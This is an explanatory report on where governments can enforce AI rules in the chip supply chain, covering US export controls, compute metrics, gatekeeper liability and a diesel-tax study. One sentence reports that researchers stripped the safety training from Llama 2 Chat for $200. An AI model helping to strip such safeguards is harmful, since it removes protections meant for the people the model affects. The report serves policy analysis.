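# Where to Enforce AI Rules: Control Points for Chips and Computing Power, and the Side Effects of Choosing Badly

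## Which points in the AI supply chain can a law act on?

The AI supply chain is the series of stages that turn silicon, data and engineering into a usable AI system. Toolmakers sell machines to chip factories, which print circuits that other companies have designed. Memory and packaging firms turn the circuits into finished chips, and server makers and resellers deliver them to data centres. Developers train models there, and businesses and individuals use the models. A law can place a duty or a ban on someone at any of these stages, and a stage where it does so is called a control point.

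Much of the legal activity so far has concerned hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips and some chipmaking tools bound for China. BIS revised the controls in each of the following years, most recently in November 2026. One reason for the focus on hardware is that chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues.

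The term "supply chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, many of which play several roles. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications, so a duty on data centres and a duty on developers can apply to the same firm. The search started from 36 model developers, and coverage is most thorough around them. The total indicates the extent of the network but does not measure market share.

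### From tools to finished chips

Chipmaking starts with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. ASML also leads the market for older deep-ultraviolet machines, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers of the chip, and their largest suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Roughly five firms in three countries account for most advanced equipment. They supply machines, spare parts, software and maintenance, and a law can act on any of these. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all do so. Japan added advanced tools, including one class of deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, to its own control list in July 2023,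 and the Netherlands followed in September 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

A chip designer's product is a digital file. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design AI chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the best-known designer in China. Nearly all designers depend on specialised software from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens in Germany, so a law can also act on that software. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting design software, hardware and chip designs without a licence. BIS said that Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, the BIS list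 of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. Penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

The foundry makes the physical chip from the design. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips; Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run leading-edge factories, and SMIC is the main foundry for Chinese designers. A foundry sees the design and knows who ordered it, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put duties on foundries. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the firms that assemble and test chips. Unless BIS has approved or otherwise recognises the designer, the law presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law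 firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the November 2026 rule left these manufacturers fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor on a common base. TSMC does much of this work, and specialists such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also package chips. US controls focused on processors until December 2024, when BIS added HBM, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

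### From servers to users

After chips leave the packaging plant, the number of companies handling them grows quickly. Perhaps ten large manufacturers, including Dell and Supermicro in the United States and Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, build them into servers. The servers then go to distributors and resellers. Nobody has a reliable count of these, since any company that buys a server can resell it. The chips also spread geographically, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranking among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

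At the data centre, the product changes from a good to a service, because the operator keeps the chips and sells computing time on them. The largest general providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all American. Other operators include specialist rental firms and developers that run their own sites. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology. A customer in one country can thus use chips in a second country that belong to a company from a third.

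Model developers combine computing power with data, some of which they buy from firms such as Scale AI and Mercor. They design, train and then refine a model, and training takes the most computation. Cen and colleagues started with 36 developers, including American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Chinese ones such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, and others from France, Canada, Germany, Israel and India. Far fewer developers train frontier models. A law can act on how a developer trains and tests a model, what it reports, and when it releases the model.

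Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough hardware can run the model. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of certain advanced models to its control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry and the associated claim of jurisdiction over weights produced abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. US export rules in any case exempt most software and technology that its owner has published without restriction, which appears to include weights that anyone may download.

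The last groups in the supply chain are deployers, which build a model into a product or use it in their own business, and the people who use the product. There are many thousands of deployers and hundreds of millions of users, in almost every country. Rules for these groups can govern particular uses that nobody at the foundry could foresee, such as a hospital's reliance on a diagnostic model.

### How an export licence works

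An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient for a given use. An American exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Not every shipment of such an item needs a licence, so the exporter then looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips have the entry 3A090, and checks the destination, recipient and intended use. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision.

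The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance whether it expects to approve or deny licence applications. In its 2023 revision of the chip rules, BIS (2023) adopted a presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. It adopted a presumption of approval for other destinations that needed a licence, unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In January 2026, BIS moved some advanced chips to case-by-case review, which carries no presumption either way, for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria.

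The licence requirement covers three kinds of movement:

- an export, from the United States to another country;
- a re-export, from one foreign country to another;
- a transfer within a country, where the item stays in the same foreign country but passes to a new user or a new use.

If a Singaporean company lawfully buys a server with controlled chips and then ships it to China, that is a re-export. If it instead sells the server to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, that is a transfer within the country, and the company needs a licence even though the server stays in Singapore.

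Before November 2026, sending advanced chips to about 40 countries required a licence, as did sending them anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the US. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved entities.

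A law can also require a licence after chips are delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner or operator of a foreign data centre must now obtain authorisation if the centre begins using installed chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries.

An American agency can require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies because US law attaches jurisdiction to the item being sold. An item can become subject to that jurisdiction in three ways.

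Origin is the simplest basis for control. An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. Applied Materials, for example, moved the assembly and testing of some partly US-made tools to South Korea. Its compliance staff reasoned that the Korean work had transformed the tools into foreign goods, a test that customs law uses but the EAR does not. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions, to resolve BIS's allegations of unlicensed re-exports.

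The second route is American content. A foreign-made product becomes subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a small group of destinations that includes Iran and North Korea. A $10 million foreign machine with $2 million of controlled US parts would therefore normally fall outside the rules when shipped to most countries. BIS has cut the threshold to zero for some items. For certain chipmaking tools bound for China, a single controlled US-origin chip inside the machine is enough to make it subject to the EAR, unless an exemption applies.

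The foreign direct product rules reach furthest, because they can cover a product that contains no American parts and never enters the United States. A direct product is something made directly with a given technology or piece of software. The rules also cover the output of a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of specified US technology. For example, an AI chip designed by a European firm and made in a Taiwanese foundry is subject to the EAR if the foundry's etching machines derive from that US technology. For advanced AI chips, this applies to shipments to any destination. Since December 2024, a foreign chipmaking tool can also be covered because it contains a chip from such a factory. According to Mondaq's account, this affects virtually every such tool in the world, although a licence is required only for the destinations and recipients that the rules specify.

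The case of Bosch, the German engineering group, shows how far down the supply chain US export controls can reach. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software using equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology. Because Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, the German-made products needed US licences. BIS fined Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 and attributed the violations partly to a compliance team too small to handle a rule introduced in 2020.

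### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS has to express computing power as a number. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually advertise operations rather than multiply-accumulates, so TPP is simply the advertised trillions of operations per second times bit length. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum across all of them.

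Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on a common scale. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so raw speed alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, the threshold at which the main control applies regardless of the chip's other features. If a chip's TPP differs between modes, the highest value counts.

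Nvidia rates the server version of its H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS doesn't use that figure to calculate TPP.

Regulators can add up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750.

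TPP, which measures how fast a chip can work, is easy to confuse with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An H100 running for a day at its rated 16-bit peak, which real training runs do not sustain, would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations. A few chips can do as much arithmetic as many chips if they run for long enough.

### Three aims

Lawmakers who choose a control point may want quite different things from it.

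One aim is to deny a capability to a foreign rival. BIS stated this aim in 2023, when it described its rules as restricting China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military. Such a rule works to the extent that the rival ends up with less computing power, or worse chips, than it would otherwise have had.

Another goal is to make developers behave safely. The target is usually a company that may lawfully own all the chips it can afford. The government wants it to test a model before release, guard the weights against theft or refrain from a dangerous training run. Such a rule could succeed without changing who has the chips.

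The third aim is to let a government see what is being built, where and by whom, which does not require denying anyone chips or computing power. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry and mandatory reporting of training compute as further options. Such a rule succeeds if it gives the government accurate information, whatever the government then does with it.

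Sastry and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the same as the third aim. Allocation means influencing who builds which systems and when, which includes both denying computing power to a rival and subsidising it for researchers. Enforcement means ensuring compliance with whatever norms a government has adopted, such as safe conduct by developers.

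A single measure can serve more than one aim. The January 2025 rule for foundries helps keep advanced chips from barred buyers. It also requires manufacturers to vet their customers and file reports, which gives BIS information about who is designing what.

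## What makes a rule enforceable at one point and not at another?

A rule is enforceable if the authority behind it can identify violators and then stop or penalize them. That depends partly on budgets and penalties, and partly on the stage of the supply chain where the rule applies. Research on computing power explains why some stages are easier to watch than others. Legal theory explains when a private company can do some of the enforcing, and a study of fuel taxes measures what happens when governments move the same duty from one stage to another.

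### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest early account of why governments might regulate AI through computing power, though they credit Tim Hwang with raising the idea in 2018. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it.

Large AI systems are detectable because they need a lot of equipment and electricity in one place. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 20,000 such chips need more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. A site of that size needs permits and a large power connection. By one estimate the paper cites, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An operator could hide a site underground or inside another industrial building,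 although nobody had yet shown that this could be done for an AI supercomputer. More often, the difficulty is that a regulator can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. To learn that, the regulator needs reports from the owner, who would have to separate AI work from other work on the site and disclose something about its customers.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has limited capacity, so one user's work displaces another's. Information is harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. However, a government can use the power to exclude others from a chip only if it has some hold over the chip's possessor.

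Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and measure their speed, memory and connections. This lets a legislature write a threshold such as the total processing performance (TPP) limits in the US rules. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field.

The fourth property is concentration. In 2020 TSMC had roughly 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors was above 90% when the paper appeared. New competitors are slow to emerge. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rule aimed at data-centre AI chips can also leave almost all other computing alone, because those chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

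Sastry and colleagues concede that these advantages may shrink. Better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and newer chips perform more operations per dollar. If developers learn to split a training run across several small data centres, the run will be harder to find. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so governments can monitor the most advanced models even as older capabilities spread. This helps a government that wants to know who leads the field, but one that fears a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, gains little from knowing that the newest models need even larger data centres.

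Some harmful work may never need much computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download, with one graphics processor and $200. A rule on large purchases of chips would affect neither project. Sastry and colleagues also expect buyers to respond to controls by smuggling chips, renting them or using uncontrolled ones. They think restrictions give China more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, though they expect this to be extremely difficult. If China succeeded, the supply chain would no longer have the concentration that made the controls possible.

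Belfield (2024), one of the paper's lead authors, extends its argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* by comparing the chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many stages of the AI supply chain have one to three. He also proposes rewarding companies and countries that accept safety oversight with access to the most advanced chips. The scheme assumes that larger training runs will continue to produce better models. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if this stopped, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could distribute their training.

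Other developments have narrowed the claim about concentration. The map of about 9,700 organisations by Cen and colleagues shows that many companies surround the few large suppliers, and the US rule of November 2026 places duties on foreign data centres long after the chips have left the factory. A regulator cannot assume that because one stage is concentrated, the next one is too.

### When a private company can do the enforcing

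A small number of firms is easy to watch, but the firms may not help enforce a rule. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should require them to help. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can refuse to certify false accounts.

Gatekeeper theory has four conditions for enforcing a rule through a gatekeeper. Penalties on wrongdoers must be too weak to deter serious misconduct. The gatekeeper must not have enough reason of its own to step in, but it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. The law must also be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

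Penalties on wrongdoers and private incentives look much the same at every point in the chip supply chain. A barred buyer in China is largely beyond the reach of American courts, and a seller does not bear the harm to security that a bad sale causes. The points differ in how reliably a company can block a barred buyer and how cheaply it can identify one.

A foundry comes closest to meeting the conditions. A designer that TSMC turns away has perhaps three other places to go for an advanced chip, and two of them, Samsung and Intel, face the same US rules. The foundry also receives the design, so it can assess the chip before making it. It knows much less about where the chip will go, because the designer may be a front for another company and the chip may change hands several times after it leaves the factory. US rules address part of this problem by presuming that an advanced logic chip is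 controlled unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

A reseller meets the buyer and can ask who owns the company and where the servers will run. But refusing a sale achieves little, because the buyer can try another reseller. Investigating a buyer's ownership takes about as much work for a small order as for a large one, so the cost per server is highest for small firms. The reseller may even be a company that the barred buyer set up, in which case it can't serve as an independent check.

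A cloud provider keeps the chips and can cut off a customer's access in the middle of a job, which a foundry or reseller can't do after delivery. It can also see usage details, such as how many chip-hours a customer buys and how the chips are connected, without reading the customer's data. But customers can move to a competitor, perhaps in a country with looser rules, and the provider earns money by granting access. Sastry and colleagues therefore warn of a "profit incentive to overgrant access" and prefer that regulators set the conditions and cloud companies carry them out.

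The opposite danger is that companies acting as enforcers may acquire authority for which they answer to nobody. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) raises this concern, while also arguing that such companies give stretched regulators promising tools. If a cloud provider faces a large fine for serving a barred customer and no penalty for rejecting a lawful one, it has good reason to reject doubtful cases. A lawful customer it rejects may have nowhere to appeal.

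### What happened when states moved the diesel tax

The effect of a control point is hard to isolate using chip rules alone, because governments usually change a rule's scope and placement together. American diesel taxes allow a cleaner comparison. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013), in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, studied states that taxed the same fuel but collected the money from different companies. Diesel passes from prime suppliers, which hold it at bulk terminals, to wholesale distributors and then to retail stations, and a state can collect its tax from any of them.

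In the textbook theory of taxation, the choice makes no difference to the price. A station that owes the tax adds it to the pump price. A supplier that owes it charges the distributor more, and the increase travels down to the same pump. The result changes if companies at one stage can evade the tax more easily. In the study's simplest model, stations are identical, new ones can enter freely and the wholesale price is fixed. Competition then forces stations to pass on the proceeds of evasion as lower prices:

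rise in pump price per 1-cent tax increase = 1 − (gallons on which stations evade tax ÷ gallons they sell)

If stations evaded tax on a tenth of their sales, for example, a one-cent increase would raise the pump price by 0.9 cents.

Nobody could know in advance which stage had the most evasion. Retail stations are numerous and expensive to audit. Distributors have used "daisy chains", in which fuel passes on paper through several dummy companies until the one that owes the tax disappears. Suppliers and distributors can also claim that their diesel is for home heating, which is untaxed, or for export to another state, and a roadside station would find either claim harder to make.

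In 1986, 37 states collected from distributors and the rest from retailers. By the end of 2006, 20 states collected from prime suppliers, and only New Jersey and Oregon collected from retailers. Of the 29 changes the study records over this period, 15 were from distributor to prime supplier, eight from retailer to distributor and five from retailer to prime supplier. Only New Jersey moved the other way, from distributor to retailer.

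Kopczuk and colleagues compared monthly pump prices before and after these changes in states with available price data. They adjusted for inflation, lasting differences between states, nationwide price changes in each month, taxes in neighbouring states, unemployment and demand for heating oil. To measure evasion, they also examined how many gallons each state taxed per year.

| Company that pays the tax to the state | Rise in pump price after a 10-cent tax increase | Taxed gallons after a move from retailer collection |
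|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8.8 cents | |
| Distributor | 9.8 cents | +6.7% |
| Prime supplier | 10.9 cents | +8.2% |

Drivers thus bore more of the tax when the state collected it further up the supply chain. The 10.9-cent estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 10 cents, or full pass-through, and the difference between distributors and retailers is only marginally significant. Wholesale prices support the explanation, since a 10-cent tax increase raised them by 2.4 cents more where prime suppliers paid the tax than where retailers did. Once the study accounted for wholesale prices, the difference at the pump almost disappeared.

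The number of gallons taxed rose in the year a state stopped collecting the tax from retailers. Moving collection further up the supply chain, from distributors to prime suppliers, had no detectable effect on that number, so most of the gain in revenue seems to have come from no longer collecting from retailers.

The study's main weakness is that states chose when to change, and some may have tightened enforcement at the same time. It found few differences between states that would explain their choices, and no gradual trend in pass-through before or after a change. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For states that moved collection from retailers to distributors, one estimate implies that pump prices afterwards rose by considerably more than the tax, which is hard to explain by evasion alone. These figures come from a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.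 The published version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016), also reports that pass-through and revenue both increased when states collected the tax further up the supply chain.

The study matters for chip rules because it separates the effect of where a duty is placed from the effect of its size. States taxed the same fuel and got different results depending on which companies had to pay. But the comparison with chips fails in several ways.

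The most important difference between diesel taxes and chip export rules is whether the end user matters. The state tax on a gallon of road diesel is the same whoever burns it, so a terminal operator does not need to know who the driver is. Whether a chip sale is legal depends on who ends up with the chip, and companies near the top of the supply chain have the least information about that. Moving enforcement upstream solved a problem for tax collectors but can make the same problem worse for export officials. Diesel is also used up when burned, whereas a chip can change owners or users for years after the manufacturer has met its obligations.

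Evasion can also do more damage to a chip rule than to a diesel tax. A state that misses 5% of its diesel tax still receives the other 95%. If a barred laboratory needs only a few thousand chips, a 5% leak from a much larger trade may supply all of them. Truckers also cannot easily replace diesel in the short run, whereas an AI developer may be able to rent computing power or use more chips of a lower grade.

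### Seven tests for a control point

Research on computing power, gatekeepers and taxes suggests seven tests. The list is a synthesis and does not appear in any of the sources. The jurisdiction test draws mainly on the structure of export law.

1. How few parties does the rule bind? A regulator can learn the business of four foundries in a way that it can't with thousands of resellers. The diesel results suggest that the largest gain comes from leaving the most crowded stage. A small number has a cost as well, since one careless foundry can let through more chips than a hundred careless resellers.

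2. How visible is the regulated act? Building a 25-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, while passing a server to a new owner is easy. Regulators can sometimes improve visibility. In October 1993, US terminals began adding red dye to untaxed diesel so that an inspector could recognise it in a truck's tank. Reported sales of taxed diesel rose by 25 to 30% that month, according to earlier research that Kopczuk and colleagues cite. This was a larger effect than they found from moving the point of collection.

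3. How easily can buyers substitute? They may be able to change supplier, buy a different chip, rent computing power or improve their algorithms. A gatekeeper's refusal is worth little if the next company will say yes.

4. Does the regulator have jurisdiction? The United States can reach a Taiwanese foundry because the foundry uses American technology and needs more of it. It has no such hold over a factory that runs entirely on Chinese tools. Jurisdiction on paper is also weaker than jurisdiction in practice, because a foreign company with no American assets, customers or suppliers can ignore a fine.

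5. Does the bound party gain by complying? A foundry that obeys keeps its access to American machines and loses one customer. A small reseller that obeys may lose its largest sale of the year. Penalties and the chance of being caught can change this calculation, as can rewards of the kind that Belfield proposes.

6. How closely does the regulated thing track the harm? A lithography machine can make processors for phones as well as for AI, and a single AI chip can run a weather forecast or help design a weapon. A rule on a specific use tracks the harm better. Where the connection is loose, the rule burdens harmless activity and also misses dangerous work that needs few chips.

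7. How long will the leverage last? A monopoly that took decades to build may last for many years. A threshold for training compute ages faster as algorithms improve. Using the leverage can itself shorten its life, because it gives barred buyers a reason to pay for alternatives that would otherwise be too expensive.

The tests often conflict. Rules near the start of the supply chain tend to bind few companies and to last, but they are only loosely tied to the harm. Rules for users are tied to it more closely, but they bind millions of people whose conduct is hard to observe. Adding up scores on the tests would also mislead, because some weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A government can require reports if visibility is poor or raise penalties if incentives are weak, but if it lacks jurisdiction, strong results on the other six tests do not help. Easy substitution can also undo much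 of a rule's effect, even when companies otherwise obey it.

### How substitution weakens a ban

Companies in a hypothetical country want 100 AI chips, but another government bans sales to them. If the ban stops 90% of direct sales and the companies have no alternative, they would get 10 chips.

Now suppose that 40% of the demand can move to rented chips in a third country. The companies rent 40 chips there and try to buy the other 60. The ban stops 90% of those purchases, or 54 chips:

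fall in supply = 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, or 54%

The companies end up with 46 chips, 40 rented and 6 bought. The ban on direct sales is as effective as before, but it now applies to only part of the demand.

By the same formula, halving the share of demand that could move to renting would reduce supply more in this example than perfecting the ban on direct sales. If the government stopped every direct sale but did nothing about renting, supply would fall by 60%. If it kept blocking 90% of direct sales and cut the share of demand that could move from 40% to 20%, supply would fall by 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

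The calculation assumes that rented chips are as good as owned ones, cost no more and are plentiful enough to meet demand. Some companies would not rent because of the price, or because the owner could cut them off, so supply would fall by more than 54%. The total also doesn't show who loses chips. If one leading developer accounted for the 40 rented chips and small firms for the other 60, the developer would lose nothing and the small firms would lose 90% of their supply. A ban meant to slow that developer would fail even though the country lost more than half its chips.

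## Do controls on chipmaking tools, memory and foundries hold?

Buyers barred by the controls have few other suppliers of advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or foundry services. The controls have made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but they have not stopped production, partly because Chinese companies bought large amounts of equipment and memory before the rules took effect.

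### Why one machine limits thousands of chips

A lithography machine helps make every chip on every wafer that passes through it. Suppose a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, for a total of 4,000 exposures. A chip has many layers, and if each wafer needs 40 exposures on this type of machine, the machine can handle 100 wafers a day. A wafer has room for about 60 large AI chips. If half of them work, one machine supports the production of 3,000 working chips a day.

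A factory can also use an older machine to print finer patterns than the machine can print in one exposure. In this method, called multi-patterning, engineers split a dense pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. If this doubles the number of exposures to 80, the machine in the example can handle only 50 wafers a day. Each additional step can also introduce defects, so yield might fall too, say to 25%. Output would then drop to 750 working chips a day, a quarter of the earlier figure.

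Memory limits output more directly. If a processor needs eight stacks of HBM, a shortage of 8,000 stacks leaves 1,000 processors unfinished.

The controls take effect at different speeds. A ban on new chipmaking machines mainly limits expansion, because installed machines can run for many years if the owner can get parts and repairs. Each chip needs its own memory, so a ban on memory starts to reduce output when the buyer's inventory runs out. A foundry can refuse an order immediately, but the customer keeps any chips it has already received.

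### Lithography and other tools

The most successful tool control is one of the oldest. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+. Chinese factories turned to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which they could still buy. They spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in China. Chinese engineers use these machines with multi-patterning to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, at higher cost and lower yield than a factory with newer equipment.

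SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, relies on foreign deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for 7-nanometre production, which TSMC introduced in 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* identifies the models as ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE has a rival machine, but nobody has confirmed its use in production, so China still has to import the DUV machines it uses in place of extreme ultraviolet ones.

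Slow and uneven rulemaking gave Chinese companies time to stock up on chipmaking tools. The United States has usually tightened its rules first and given Japan and the Netherlands time to follow. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. The expected fall may reflect early buying by Chinese factories, but strong demand elsewhere would also reduce China's share.

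The United States already has a legal basis for restricting most foreign tools. According to Mondaq, the December 2024 rules cover a short list of advanced tools sent anywhere in China, and almost all other controlled tools sent to certain factories on the Entity List. BIS initially marked 16 organisations for this stricter treatment. It also told exporters to assume that any chipmaking tool contains an American chip, which makes it hard for a foreign toolmaker to argue that the rules do not apply.

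But BIS exempted exports from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because it expected them to run their own controls. The Dutch government therefore decides whether a Dutch machine can be exported, even if the machine contains enough American technology for BIS to claim jurisdiction. This avoids conflict with allies, but it also lets the least strict of them determine what China can buy.

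American toolmakers have no such exemption when they ship through a foreign subsidiary. In February 2026, Applied Materials settled for about $252 million over equipment worth about $126 million. The equipment still needed a licence, even though work was done on it in South Korea and the company's subsidiary there is a separate legal entity.

The case suggests that BIS can punish a large toolmaker more easily than it can prevent a shipment. Applied Materials could not ignore the agency because its headquarters are in the United States, but the settlement came after the tools had left South Korea and did not bring them back. The penalty was also less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. Whether such a fine deters others depends on the chance of detection. If a toolmaker earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and would be fined $2 per dollar if caught, the expected fine exceeds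 the profit only when the chance of detection is above 15%. Legal costs and the possible loss of export privileges would lower that threshold.

### High-bandwidth memory

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency justified controls on HBM by its importance for advanced AI models and supercomputers. The rule uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

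memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

The control applies to stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 400 gigabytes per second and occupies 100 square millimetres, for example, has a density of 4. The threshold was low enough to cover all the HBM then in production, including HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung, which BIS can control through the foreign direct product rules.

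HBM already packaged with a processor is subject to the rules for that processor, so it could still enter China lawfully inside any AI chip that BIS allowed Nvidia or AMD to sell there.

Chinese companies again had warning. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the restrictions. BIS issued the rule on 2 December but did not require compliance with the memory controls until 31 December, which gave companies another four weeks to stockpile.

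China might eventually make its own HBM, so BIS also restricts equipment for factories that produce advanced DRAM, the memory from which HBM is built. BIS had trouble defining "advanced". It originally set the limit at the 18-nanometre generation, then in December 2024 replaced that label with technical values from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later, it concluded that the roadmap described a theoretical design and that real 18-nanometre memory was less dense, so the definition missed some of the factories BIS had meant to cover.

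The January 2025 rule corrected this by raising the maximum size of a memory cell from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowering the minimum density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also covered memory chips with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections used to stack chips. A factory that makes older memory can therefore fall under the controls if it produces chips for stacking.

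### How a foundry decides whether it needs a licence

Foundry controls address another way Chinese companies can get AI chips, by ordering them from advanced factories abroad. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a component made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip, but Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

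BIS advised foundries to investigate any product that had HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The agency later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a chip just below that threshold and have another company combine it with others in a more powerful package. Even a foundry that receives the design may be unable to check the chip's performance, because contracts can forbid it to analyse the design file and the file does not always make performance clear.

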